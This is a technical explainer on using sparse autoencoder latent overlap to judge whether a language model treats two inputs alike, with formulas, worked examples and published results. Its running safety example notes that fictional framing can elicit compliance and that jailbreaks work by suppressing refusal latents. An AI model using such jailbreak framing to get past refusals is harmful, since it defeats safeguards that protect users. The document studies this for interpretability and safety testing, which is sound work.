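# Comparing sparse autoencoder features to judge whether a model processes two inputs alike

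## What the comparison is and what it is meant to show

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Its learned units are called latents. A trained SAE may have thousands or millions of latents, but nearly all of them are zero on any one word of text, and people can often label the few that are active. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, built SAEs to find out what a model represents. They can also use SAEs to compare two inputs. They run both through the model, list the latents that each one activates, and measure how much the lists overlap. They treat high overlap as evidence that the model processes the two inputs alike.

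People most want such evidence for safety testing, because evaluators can try only a small part of what users will later type. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) described the hope that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety". They added that the analysis would first have to hold on inputs unlike those it started from.

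Suppose evaluators gave a chat model 400 harmful requests and it refused them all. A user then asks for a methamphetamine recipe written as film dialogue, and none of the tested requests was quite like this one. An analyst runs the new request through the model, feeds the activations to an SAE, and finds 60 active latents, 51 of which also fired on at least one tested request. Several of the 51 have labels such as "illegal drugs" or "step-by-step instructions". The analyst argues that the model will refuse again because the same latents fire.

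Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a plain request for a methamphetamine synthesis and looked for the latents that made it more likely to say "cannot". The strongest estimated contribution came from a general harm latent, which is active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. A latent this broad is useful to the analyst because it could link a new request to old ones that share none of its wording.

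### From an activation vector to a list of latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an activation vector h, which is a list of numbers. Most of the SAEs discussed here read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Researchers have to choose which layer to train an SAE on. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used a layer five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4.

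Single entries of h rarely mean much by themselves. The working assumption behind SAEs is that the model represents a property (a language, a topic, a bug in a piece of code) as a direction in the space of activation vectors, and that it packs in more such directions than the space has dimensions, at the price of some interference between them. Training an SAE is a search for those directions. The encoder turns h into a longer vector z, with one entry per latent, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

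    z = s(W_enc h + b_enc)
    ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. Some versions subtract b_dec from h before encoding, which is equivalent to using a different b_enc. Column i of W_dec is the direction d_i for latent i, so the second line is the sum of z_i d_i over the active latents, plus b_dec. The full set of latents is the SAE's dictionary, and their number is its width. The function s sets most entries of z to zero. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses dictionaries of 16,384 latents, of which about 10 to 20 are active on a typical token. The largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues had about 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on average.

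In the basic version, training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two terms:

    L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second grows with the total activation of the latents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, explains that without the first term the encoder could produce tidy sparse labels that do not preserve the original activation, and without the second it could use many small values on every example. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first, and no principle determines its value. Templeton and colleagues concede that the loss is only a proxy for interpretability, their actual goal, and that they do not know how to tell whether they balanced the two terms well.

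A dictionary that scores better on both reconstruction and sparsity is not always a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent per token could reconstruct every vector perfectly and have no interesting structure. Many dictionaries can therefore fit the same activations, so an active set is always relative to one trained SAE. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against treating any SAE as "the" unique basis of the model's features.

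Which latents are active also depends on s, which is commonly ReLU, TopK or JumpReLU. ReLU keeps every positive value and sets the rest to zero. TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps only the k largest values. JumpReLU, the subject of *Jumping Ahead* (2024), keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold, and training sets a separate threshold for each latent, as *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes. These rules can produce different active sets from the same vector. Suppose four latents have values of 2.1, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.4 before s. ReLU leaves the first three active, TopK with k = 2 leaves the first and second, and JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5, 1.0, 0.1 and 0.5 leaves the first and third. Under TopK, the number of active latents is also fixed, so every latent that enters the set pushes another out. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) raises this as an objection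 to using TopK SAEs to test whether active sets grow as a description gets richer.

Few analysts will train their own SAE. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released JumpReLU SAEs for all layers of Google's open Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every SAE for a pretrained model has a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat version. That counterpart is the natural choice for the refusal case, because the chat model is the one that refuses. An analyst who has only an SAE trained on the pretrained model should first check that it reconstructs the chat model's activations well.

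### Latents, features and labels

A latent is a unit of the SAE, while a feature is a property that the model itself represents, and a latent may or may not capture it. The literature often doesn't distinguish the two. Templeton and colleagues, for example, call latents "features", as does Karne. Bolik and colleagues separate the terms, as does *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026).

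Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. The dictionary therefore has no separate latent for much of the knowledge the model evidently has. Matching latents to features is hard even where both exist. Suvorikova and colleagues compare latents from two SAEs by the directions they add to the reconstruction, by the inputs on which they fire, and by their effect on the model's output. These comparisons can disagree completely. They prove that two latents can fire in perfect proportion to each other while their directions are at right angles, and that two latents with identical directions may never fire together, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations exactly.

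Labels add another layer of interpretation. There are thousands of latents, too many to read through by hand, so a language model reads the texts on which each latent fires most strongly and writes a short description. Neuronpedia, a public directory, provides such descriptions for many open SAEs. The descriptions can miss what a latent responds to more weakly. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge fires most strongly on references to the bridge, but it also fires weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A description can also be too broad and still score well in an automated test. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", where an explanation covering every "stop" scored highly.

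The opposite error, in which a latent stays at zero on an input that fits its label, is harder to notice. Karne looked for it in Gemma 3 27B by taking latents with content labels that had fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, then checking whether they fired on other versions of the sentence. At layer 53, they failed to fire on 7.3% of English rewordings and 30.1% of Serbian versions (averaged over the Latin and Cyrillic scripts). The labels did not indicate this gap. If the film-script request had been in Serbian, the "illegal drugs" latent might well have been missing from the list, and the analyst could have mistaken a weakness of the latent for a difference in content.

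### Why compare latents at all

An analyst could skip the SAE and compare the two activation vectors directly, usually by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which equals 1 when they point the same way. This takes very little compute and avoids the SAE's reconstruction error. But the analyst can't tell from a cosine of 0.9 what the remaining difference consists of. The film script and a tested request might differ in tone, in language, or in whether the model represents a harmful purpose, and any of these differences could produce the same figure.

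The analyst can use latents to examine the mismatch. Nine of the 60 active latents never fired on a tested request. If their labels concern screenplays and quotation marks, the difference looks harmless, although a fictional frame is also a well-known way to get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. If one is labeled "compliance with the user", the analyst has a reason to test the request before trusting the comparison. In either case, the analyst can check which texts activate a latent and how switching it off changes the output.

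This makes the comparison easier to inspect, but the evidence does not show that it is more accurate. Bolik and colleagues took words that people had sorted into categories, such as birds, and tested whether overlap between the sets of active features recovers those categories. Overlap did no better than cosine similarity on the raw activations, and its rankings of how typical each item is of its category were essentially uncorrelated with human rankings. It followed similarities in the model's own activations more closely than it followed human judgements. The poor match with human judgements matters less for the refusal case, which concerns the model's processing rather than human categories. But readable labels do not show that the comparison as a whole matches human judgements of similarity.

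### Three inferences in one argument

The analyst argues that the same latents fire on both inputs, that the model therefore computes the same thing for both, and that it therefore behaves the same way. Each of these three steps needs its own support.

The analyst can measure whether the same latents fire, but the result can mislead in both directions. Templeton and colleagues found several latents that activate on a wide variety of prompts because the prompts are formatted as a chat between a human and an assistant. Some of the analyst's 51 shared latents would probably also fire on a request for a cake recipe. Conversely, small changes in wording can remove latents that one would expect to stay active. Bolik and colleagues recorded the latents active on a noun and then put compatible adjectives in front of it, as in "yellow shovel". Typically between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents dropped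 out, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. Part of this turnover may come from the dictionary, where several narrow latents can divide up one feature or a specific latent can replace a general one.

A model may still process two inputs differently when their lists of active latents agree. A list covers only one layer, and it leaves out how strongly each latent fires and whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. It also gives every latent equal weight, though some affect the output more than others. Templeton and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and switched off the active latents one at a time. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effect on the answer. The "California" latent was influential for this question but had little effect when the question was about the biggest rival of Bryant's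 team.

The mathematics gives a reason to expect such shifts. In the first-order approximation that Suvorikova and colleagues use, removing latent i changes the model's output by

    −z_i J d_i

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activation vector. The direction d_i is the same for every input, but J in general is not. A latent can therefore fire with equal strength on two requests and move the output differently on each, because the rest of the model is in a different state.

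Refusal shows how two requests can share many latents and still be processed differently. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied two chat models and found that separate sets of latents carry harm and refusal, that the harm latents causally affect the refusal latents, and that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a refusal) work by suppressing the refusal latents. The film-script request could therefore share every harm latent with the tested requests, and the model could still provide the recipe. This could happen even with an overlap of 51 in 60, if only a few refusal latents were missing. A containment score, the share of the new request's latents that fired before, would not reflect their absence at all.

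The last step, inferring the same behaviour from the same computation, can fail because one procedure can give different results on different inputs. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet has a latent that fires on code functions that perform addition, and the model can add correctly in two cases and get two different sums. Similarly, a model might assess the harm in two requests the same way and find one just harmful enough to refuse and the other slightly below that threshold. Measuring how often this happens requires behavioural tests on new requests.

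The analyst's 60 latents also come from the request alone, before the model has begun its answer, whereas behaviour develops over the whole reply. A refusal extends over many tokens, and Yeo and colleagues found that methods that use only the first token of the reply were poor at finding the latents behind it. A model may open with an apology and then write the scene anyway, or start the scene and stop before the chemistry.

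## Computing the overlap score

The same two inputs can have an overlap of 0.41 or 0.75, depending on how the analyst computes it. The analyst first has to choose a layer, the token positions to compare, the value above which a latent counts as active, and a way to combine several tokens into one list, and then has to choose a score. A small example shows the effect of each choice.

| Latent | 12 | 40 | 77 | 103 | 250 | 310 |
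|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on the tested input | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Activation on the new input | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Three latents fire on both inputs. Latents 103 and 250 fire only on the tested input, and latent 310 fires only on the new one, where it is the strongest latent. In the refusal case, latent 310 might respond to screenplays.

### Layers and token positions

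Each layer has its own SAE, so latent 12 at layer 20 is unrelated to latent 12 at layer 21. The analyst computes a separate score for each layer, then reports one of them or an average. This choice can substantially affect the result. Karne computed Jaccard overlap at all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. Overlap between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases averaged 0.39 over the whole network but reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Overlap between English sentences and English rewordings averaged 0.63 and stayed roughly flat across layers.

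An analyst who tries every layer and reports the best one could therefore raise a score by almost half without learning anything new about the inputs. It is better to choose the layer in advance, using other data. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how changes to a prompt alter its latents, and picked the layers for their safety classifiers by performance on unmodified validation prompts. For refusal, a layer whose latents separate harmful from harmless text is a sensible candidate. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, a release of SAEs for the Qwen language models, built a toxicity detector from a handful of latents that fire more often on toxic text. The detector reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.90 on English, and worked best in a narrow band of middle-to-late layers.

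Comparisons within a layer usually use the last token of the input. In these models a token's activation vector can depend only on that token and those before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole input. Karne used the last token, as did the Qwen Team when they compared benchmarks. Karne also tried mean pooling, which averages over tokens. More similar pairs still scored higher than less similar ones, but only the last token separated related sentences cleanly from unrelated ones. Using the last token also makes the score less sensitive to length. Serbian sentences take about 45 tokens in Cyrillic and 40 in Latin script, and Karne found no relation between this difference and the size of the active sets.

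In chat models, the last token before the reply usually belongs to the template that opens the assistant's turn, so the matches are likely to include latents for the chat format.

If the two inputs share a phrase, the analyst can compare the latents on that phrase alone. Mei and Ma did this with 1,000 prompts, which they varied by adding irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper, or by making small edits to wording and punctuation. They measured the size of the activation changes that recurred in the same direction across several variants. In all 27 SAEs they tried, new context and wrappers produced larger recurring changes than small edits did, even though the compared phrase stayed the same. A film-script frame also adds new context around a request, so the latents on the word "methamphetamine" may differ between a scripted request and a plain one.

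A comparison over all tokens can pick up latents that a single position misses. Bolik and colleagues took the latents that dropped out at a noun when they made the description more specific, and checked whether the same latents had been active earlier in the network at any position of the prompt. In Mistral-7B, up to roughly 80% of them had been, so a latent that is absent from one position may still have helped process the input. However, the analyst should usually leave out the first token, because in some models its activation vector is extremely large. The Qwen Team filtered such vectors out of the data used to train its SAEs, so the SAEs never learned to reconstruct them.

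### Thresholds and pooling

Most studies count a latent as active if its value is above zero, but how strict this test is depends on the SAE. With ReLU, a value of 0.001 is enough. With JumpReLU, the value must exceed the latent's threshold, and most active latents are well above theirs. In the layer-31 SAE that Karne examined, the median active latent had 1.67 times its threshold value, but 11.6% of active latents were within 10% of the threshold, where a slight change to the input could switch them off.

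The analyst can set the activation cut-off above zero. If a latent must exceed 0.75 to count, latent 250 drops out of the example and the Jaccard index rises from 3/6 to 3/5. If it must exceed 1, the tested input keeps latents 12 and 40, the new input keeps 12, 40 and 310, and the index is 2/3. No single cut-off suits all SAEs. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried cut-offs from 0 to 4 in *Less is Enough*, a study of training data for language models. In Karne's SAE the median activation was 518, so none of those cut-offs would have removed any latents.

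TopK SAEs have no such cut-off in the encoder. They keep a fixed number of latents per token, 50 or 100 in the Qwen Team's release. Suppose that k is 4 and the SAE keeps latents 12, 40, 77 and 103 on the tested input. On the new input, latent 103 has a value of 0.8 before selection, but latent 310 displaces it, so the Jaccard index is 3/5. An SAE with a threshold of 0.5 would have kept latent 103 on both inputs and given 4/5. Under TopK, one new latent therefore lowers the score twice, by its own presence and by the absence of the latent it displaced. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines the reliability of TopK SAEs with a related measure, how often a rare latent that fires on a text still fires on a paraphrase.

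An analyst who compares several tokens must also pool their activations into one list. Union pooling includes every latent that fires on at least one token. Maximum pooling keeps each latent's highest value, and mean pooling keeps its average. If any value above zero counts as active, all three give the same active set, because activations are never negative, so one positive value makes both the maximum and the mean positive. The results differ once the analyst sets a higher cut-off or uses a score that depends on activation strength. For example, if latent 310 fires on only one of the new input's 12 tokens, with a value of 6, its maximum is 6 and its mean is 0.5. A cut-off of 1 then keeps it under maximum pooling and removes it under mean pooling.

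Mean pooling favors latents that stay active across the text, such as those for its topic or format. Maximum pooling gives full weight to a latent that fires on a single word, which seems safer when one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one. However, with maximum pooling, a 500-token prompt has more chances than a 20-token prompt to activate any given latent, so the analyst should compare inputs of similar length or sample the same number of tokens from each.

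Whichever pooling rule the analyst picks, it is best to encode each token with the SAE before pooling. The average of several activation vectors may be unlike any the SAE was trained on, and it may activate latents that don't fire on any of the individual tokens.

### Scores for two inputs

Let T and N be the sets of latents active on the tested input and the new input, and let t_i and n_i be the activations of latent i on those inputs. T_k and N_k contain the k strongest latents in T and N, respectively.

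    Jaccard            |T ∩ N| / |T ∪ N|
    containment        |T ∩ N| / |N|
    top-k overlap      |T_k ∩ N_k| / k
    weighted Jaccard   Σ min(t_i, n_i) / Σ max(t_i, n_i)
    cosine             Σ t_i n_i / (√Σ t_i² · √Σ n_i²)

In the example, the two inputs share three latents, and six latents are active on at least one input, so the Jaccard index is 3/6 = 0.50. Containment is 3/4 = 0.75, because three of the new input's four latents also fired on the tested input. The weighted Jaccard index is the sum of the smaller values, 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, divided by the sum of the larger ones, 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 6 = 14.5, which gives 0.41. The cosine is 17/33.4 = 0.51.

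The next table repeats the calculation with two changes to the new input's activations. Latent 310 barely fires in the middle column, and every activation is twice as large in the last column.

| Score | Original example | Latent 310 at 0.1 instead of 6 | All new activations doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Containment | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
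| Weighted Jaccard | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Cosine | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

Jaccard and containment do not account for how strongly each latent fires. In the original example, latent 310 carries half of the new input's total activation, but both scores would be the same if it fired only weakly. An analyst who reports only a containment of 0.75 would leave out that the new input's strongest latent never fired on the tested input.

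Containment also doesn't reflect the loss of latents 103 and 250, just as it wouldn't reflect absent refusal latents in the film-script case. The reverse containment, the share of the tested input's latents that fire on the new one, does reflect the loss, and here it is 3/5 = 0.60. Reporting both directions takes no extra work, although with a TopK SAE and a single token they are always equal because both sets have k members.

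Top-k overlap uses strength only to rank the latents and discards everything below rank k. The result can depend heavily on k. In the example, it is 0 for k = 1, 0.50 for k = 2 and 0.67 for k = 3. Published versions also divide the number of shared latents by different quantities, so a reader has to know which version a report uses. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), which applies one shared SAE to several language models, reports the Jaccard index of the 32 strongest latents. Averaged over 4,096 matched text positions, the index was about 0.6 for every pair of models. With 32 latents on each side, a Jaccard index of 0.6 means that 24 are shared, which is a top-k overlap of 0.75.

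Weighted Jaccard accounts for activation strength, but latents with large activations dominate it. In the SAE that Karne examined, thresholds ranged from about 200 to 5,200, so some latents outweigh many others whenever they fire. Dividing each latent's value by its typical size on a reference sample reduces the problem. Mei and Ma rescaled activations similarly, using unmodified training prompts, before fitting their classifiers. Weighted Jaccard also drops when every latent fires more strongly on one input, even if their proportions stay the same.

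Cosine does not change with overall strength, as the last column of the table shows. But squaring makes the strongest latents count even more, so the cosine can be 0.96 even when several weak latents fire on only one input. It also differs from the cosine between the two activation vectors. Like the other four scores, it treats every latent as separate, even two whose directions are nearly the same. None of the five scores reflects how much a latent affects the model's output.

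*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) lists several older set measures. The Dice score is twice the number of shared latents divided by the sum of the two set sizes (6/9 = 0.67 here). The overlap coefficient is the number of shared latents divided by the size of the smaller set (3/4 = 0.75). Simple matching also counts latents absent from both sets as agreement, which makes it useless for this purpose. With a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the two inputs in the example agree on all but three, so the score is 0.9998.

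*The Geometry of Concepts* uses these formulas to compare two latents over many inputs, rather than two inputs over many latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for image models, measuring how often a general latent is active when a more specific one is. A high value in these comparisons means that two latents tend to fire together. It doesn't show whether the model processes two particular inputs alike, so readers should check whether a "Jaccard similarity" in an SAE paper compares latents or inputs.

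If neither input activates any latent, the Jaccard index is 0/0, which is undefined. This is rare for full active sets but common when the analyst keeps only latents on one subject, such as harm. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), which compares sets of ordinary neurons, defines the index as 1 in this case. Mei and Ma face a similar case when no latent qualifies for their score, and they treat the score as unavailable rather than zero. For a safety comparison, it is better to record the score as missing, because a value of 1 would indicate perfect agreement when there is no evidence of any.

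### From one tested input to a tested set

Evaluators rarely have just one tested input. With m of them, whose active sets are T_1 to T_m, there are several ways to score a new one:

    nearest tested input    max over j of J(T_j, N)
    average overlap         (1/m) Σ_j J(T_j, N)
    pooled containment      |N ∩ (T_1 ∪ … ∪ T_m)| / |N|

Here J is the Jaccard index, though any of the other pair scores would work. The nearest-input score depends on a single comparison, which the analyst can check by hand. It tends to rise as the tested set grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a close match. Average overlap does not have this tendency, but it is lower when the tested set is varied. If the 400 refused requests cover drugs, fraud, weapons and harassment, a new drug request will have a low average even if it is nearly identical to one of them.

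The 51 of 60 latents in the refusal case are an example of pooled containment, and the 51 need not all have fired on the same tested request. Suppose that latent i fires on a share p_i of requests like the tested ones, and that evaluators draw the m tested requests independently. The chance that the latent is missing from all of them is (1 − p_i)^m, so the expected containment is

    (1/|N|) Σ_{i in N} [1 − (1 − p_i)^m]

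As m grows, every term with p_i above zero approaches 1. A latent that fires on 1% of requests has a 63% chance of appearing in a pool of 100 and a 98% chance in a pool of 400. If all 60 latents fired at that rate, the analyst would expect to find about 59 of them in the pool of 400, and 51 would be a low count. Even a latent that fires on one request in a thousand has a 33% chance of appearing in the larger pool. So a pooled score means little until the analyst knows how unrelated inputs score against the same pool.

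Pooling also discards information about which latents fired together. Suppose the example included a second tested input, a harmless request for film dialogue that activates latents 310, 501, 502 and 503. Pooled containment would rise from 0.75 to 1.00, because latent 310 would now be in the pool. But there would still be no tested input that activates the screenplay latent together with latents 12, 40 and 77, the combination that makes the new request unusual. The nearest-input score would stay at 0.50, and the average would fall to 0.32.

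The analyst can check for this by counting pairs of latents. The new input's four latents form six pairs, and only three of them fired together on a tested input, so the pairwise containment is 0.50. Pair counts also rise with the size of the pool, but more slowly, because two latents fire together less often than either one fires.

*Qwen-Scope* compares benchmarks using the same pooled quantity. It takes the union of last-token active sets over all the questions in each benchmark, then computes containment between the unions. The MATH pool (competition problems) contained 63% of the latents in the GSM8K pool (elementary word problems), while the GSM8K pool contained 10% of those in the MATH pool. These percentages imply that MATH activates about six times as many latents as GSM8K, and that the Jaccard index between the pools is only about 0.09. *Qwen-Scope* concludes that a test suite that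 includes MATH can drop GSM8K with little loss. However, some of the 63% may reflect the size of the MATH pool, and the figure doesn't show that any single MATH question resembles a GSM8K question.

The Qwen Team also measured how quickly such a pool fills up by computing the share of a benchmark's latents that a random subset of n questions activates. They combined this curve with the size of the full pool into a redundancy score, which is high when a few questions already activate most of the latents and the benchmark has few latents for its length. Across 17 benchmarks, the ranking by this score correlated at about 0.85 with a ranking by how well small subsets of questions preserved the order of 26 model checkpoints. An early plateau can therefore be informative about a benchmark, but it makes a containment score less useful, because beyond the plateau nearly any input similar to the benchmark's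 questions will score close to 1.

### Coverage scores for benchmarks

Some studies turn the question round and ask which latents a set of inputs fails to activate. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, start with mean pooling. For latent c and test item i, which has L_i tokens, they average the activations z_c over the tokens. They then add up these averages over the items of benchmark b and divide by the mean total of all K latents in the dictionary:

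    s_ci = (1/L_i) Σ_j z_c(token j of item i)
    χ_bc = Σ_i s_ci / [(1/K) Σ_c' Σ_i s_c'i]

A latent with χ = 1 has exactly average coverage. If we treat the tested input in the example as a benchmark with a single one-token item and assume the dictionary has 1,000 latents, the activations sum to 8.5, so their mean is 0.0085. Latent 12 then scores 4/0.0085 = 471, latent 250 scores 59, and latent 310 scores 0. A latent's overall coverage is its χ averaged over all the benchmarks in a suite, and Bohacek and colleagues call the latent missing if this average is below a small cut-off.

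They applied the method mainly to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and ten benchmarks for facts, mathematics, reasoning, and ethics and bias. A few latents, including one for English Premier League football, had very high coverage, but most had little. The full suite missed 314 latents, or about 1%, while all but one of the individual benchmarks missed at least 30%. Pooling helps explain the difference, because a latent covered by any one benchmark doesn't count as missing from the suite.

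The gaps matter for the refusal case because an analyst who relied on these benchmarks would have little evidence about requests to role-play. One of the ten least covered latents has a label about keeping professional boundaries when asked to role-play, and several of the missing latents are about the assistant explaining its limits.

The scores were stable when Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the items. They do not treat activation as proof of ability, because a benchmark can activate a latent on questions that the model gets wrong. They therefore compute a separate performance score, which averages the model's results with more weight on items where the latent is more active. They note that this score can also be misleading, since a latent may look like a weakness only because it fires on the hardest questions. The coverage formula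 adds up activation strengths, so one very strong activation can count for as much as many weak ones, and a latent with naturally large values will seem well covered.

Li and colleagues avoid this by counting latents as either on or off. They pool by maximum, write g_i(x) for the pooled value of latent i on input x, and set

    A_i(x) = 1 if g_i(x) > δ, and 0 otherwise

Li and colleagues first use a language model to pick out the latents relevant to a task, such as detecting toxic text. They then collect the relevant latents that are active on at least one example in a large reference corpus, and do the same for a set of training examples. Their coverage score is the size of the second collection divided by the size of the first. They generate new training examples to activate the missing latents, which are those in the first collection but not the second.

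In toxicity detection, coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with the performance of the model fine-tuned on the data. Performance rose steadily as Li and colleagues covered 30%, 60%, 90% and all of the missing latents. Adding more examples without covering more latents helped only a little. Raising the cut-off from 1 to 2 hardly changed the number of missing latents but improved performance, which they attribute to the removal of weak and noisy activations. At a cut-off of 4, too few latents were left and performance fell. They caution that latents from a single layer may not be enough for complex reasoning.

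This is good evidence that coverage helps in choosing training data. It supports the analyst's argument less strongly, because Li and colleagues changed the model by training it on the missing latents, whereas evaluators who test a latent don't change the model.

Their score also differs from containment because it divides one set's size by the other's and does not require the two sets to share any members. If the tested input in the example is the reference corpus and the new input is the training data, coverage is 4/5 = 0.80. Only three of the reference latents fire on the training data, so the containment is 3/5 = 0.60.

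## Deciding what counts as high overlap

Whether an overlap of 0.5 is high depends on how unrelated inputs score under the same settings, and on how far the score drops when someone merely rewords an input. In Gemma 3 27B, Karne found an average Jaccard index of 0.13 between English sentences and unrelated Russian ones, and 0.63 between English sentences and their rewordings. A score of 0.5 would be far above the average for unrelated sentences and somewhat below the average for rewordings. Serbian sentences and their Russian translations also averaged 0.5. But if an analyst pools latents over 1,000 tokens, two unrelated inputs could score 0.85 by chance, and 0.5 would be low.

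The analyst therefore needs two baseline overlaps, one from unrelated inputs and one from rewordings that preserve meaning. Either can mislead without the other. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* gives both for rare latents in TopK SAEs. When such a latent fired on a text, it also fired on a paraphrase of that text 69% of the time, and on a paraphrase of a different text 45% of the time. A modified method raised the first figure to 76%, but it also raised the second to 51%, so the gap between them grew by only about one percentage point.

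### Overlap by chance

Let p_i be the probability that latent i fires on a randomly chosen token, and take one token from each of two unrelated inputs. If the latent's firing on one token is independent of its firing on the other, it fires on both with probability p_i², and on at least one with probability p_i + p_i − p_i². Adding these up over the dictionary gives

    expected shared latents    Σ p_i²
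    expected union             Σ (2p_i − p_i²)
    chance overlap             ≈ Σ p_i² / Σ (2p_i − p_i²)

The last line is an approximation because the average of a ratio is not exactly the ratio of the averages. The difference is small when the union contains dozens of latents.

Suppose that a dictionary has 16,384 latents, of which 20 fire on half of all tokens and the other 16,364 fire on 0.25% of tokens. An average token then activates about 51 latents, 10 from the first group and 41 from the second. If the analyst pools n tokens by union, the same formulas apply with p_i replaced by the chance that the latent fires at least once:

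    q_i = 1 − (1 − p_i)^n

| | One token | 100 tokens pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given rare latent is active | 0.25% | 22% |
| Expected shared latents, frequent + rare | 5 + 0.1 | 20 + 802 |
| Expected union, frequent + rare | 15 + 82 | 20 + 6,445 |
| Chance overlap | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Chance overlap without the 20 frequent latents | 0.001 | 0.12 |

With one token, nearly all of the chance overlap comes from the 20 frequent latents, although they make up only about a fifth of a typical active set. Pooling reverses this. Over 100 tokens, each input activates more than a fifth of the dictionary, and the rare latents alone produce a chance overlap of 0.12, more than twice that of the whole dictionary with one token. At 1,000 tokens, the chance overlap is 0.85 with or without the frequent latents. Removing the frequent latents therefore eliminates most of the chance overlap in single-token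 comparisons, but long pooled inputs need a different pooling rule or a higher activation cut-off.

Individual pairs vary around these averages. If the latents also fire independently of each other, the number of latents that two single tokens share has a standard deviation of about 2, so unrelated pairs will often score between 0.01 and 0.09.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they compare which species occur at which sites. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* develops significance tests for the Jaccard index under a null model in which the two records are independent. An analyst who borrows such a test should give each latent its own firing rate. Using the same average rate for all 16,384 latents in the example would put the chance overlap for one token at 0.0016, roughly a thirtieth of the correct value, and almost every unrelated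 pair would look significantly similar.

The independence assumption fails whenever two inputs share a language, subject or format. Suppose a latent fires on 25% of tokens in computer code and never elsewhere, and code makes up 1% of all text. Its overall rate is 0.25%, so the formula gives about a 0.0006% chance that it fires on both of two tokens. If both inputs are code, the chance is 6.25%, or 10,000 times higher. Even unrelated requests to a chat model share the chat format, so their overlap will usually exceed the calculated figure.

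Pooling adds the assumption that whether a latent fires on one token is independent of whether it fires on the next, but many latents fire on runs of neighboring tokens. If every rare latent in the example fired in runs of ten, 100 tokens would give each one about ten separate chances to appear rather than 100, and the chance overlap would fall from 0.13 to about 0.04.

The calculation helps with choosing settings and catching mistakes, but it can't replace a measured baseline. Karne's SAEs activate 10 to 20 of their 16,384 latents per token. If all latents fired equally often, the chance overlap would be about 0.0005, but Karne measured 0.13. Much of the difference is probably because some latents fire frequently and Karne always compared the ends of sentences. The measured figure also applies only to English–Russian pairs. Two unrelated English sentences would probably score higher because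 they share a language and a script. Karne compares the English rewordings with a perfect score of 1 rather than with unrelated English text.

### What dense latents contribute

Latents that fire on a large share of all tokens are called dense. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) sets the limit at 10% of tokens. The simplest approach is to drop every latent above such a limit before computing the score. This lowers the chance overlap more than it lowers the scores of related inputs. For example, suppose two tokens each have 10 dense and 41 rare latents active, and share 5 of the dense ones and 20 of the rare ones. Dropping the dense latents leaves their overlap at about 0.32 (from 25/77 to 20/62), while the chance overlap falls from 0.05 to 0.001.

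A gentler option is to keep the dense latents and give them less weight. Search engines do something similar with common words, and *Latent Terms* (2026) treats SAE latents as a vocabulary suited to BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents that gives rare words more weight. Applied to the Jaccard index, the idea gives

    w_i = log(1/p_i)
    rarity-weighted Jaccard = (Σ w_i over T ∩ N) / (Σ w_i over T ∪ N)

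In the example, a latent that fires on half of all tokens has a weight of 0.69, and a rare one has a weight of 5.99. With these weights, the chance overlap for one token drops to about 0.008. The analyst has to estimate each latent's firing rate, p_i, from a reference sample of text similar to the inputs. A latent that never fires in the sample would get an infinite weight, so p_i needs a small minimum value.

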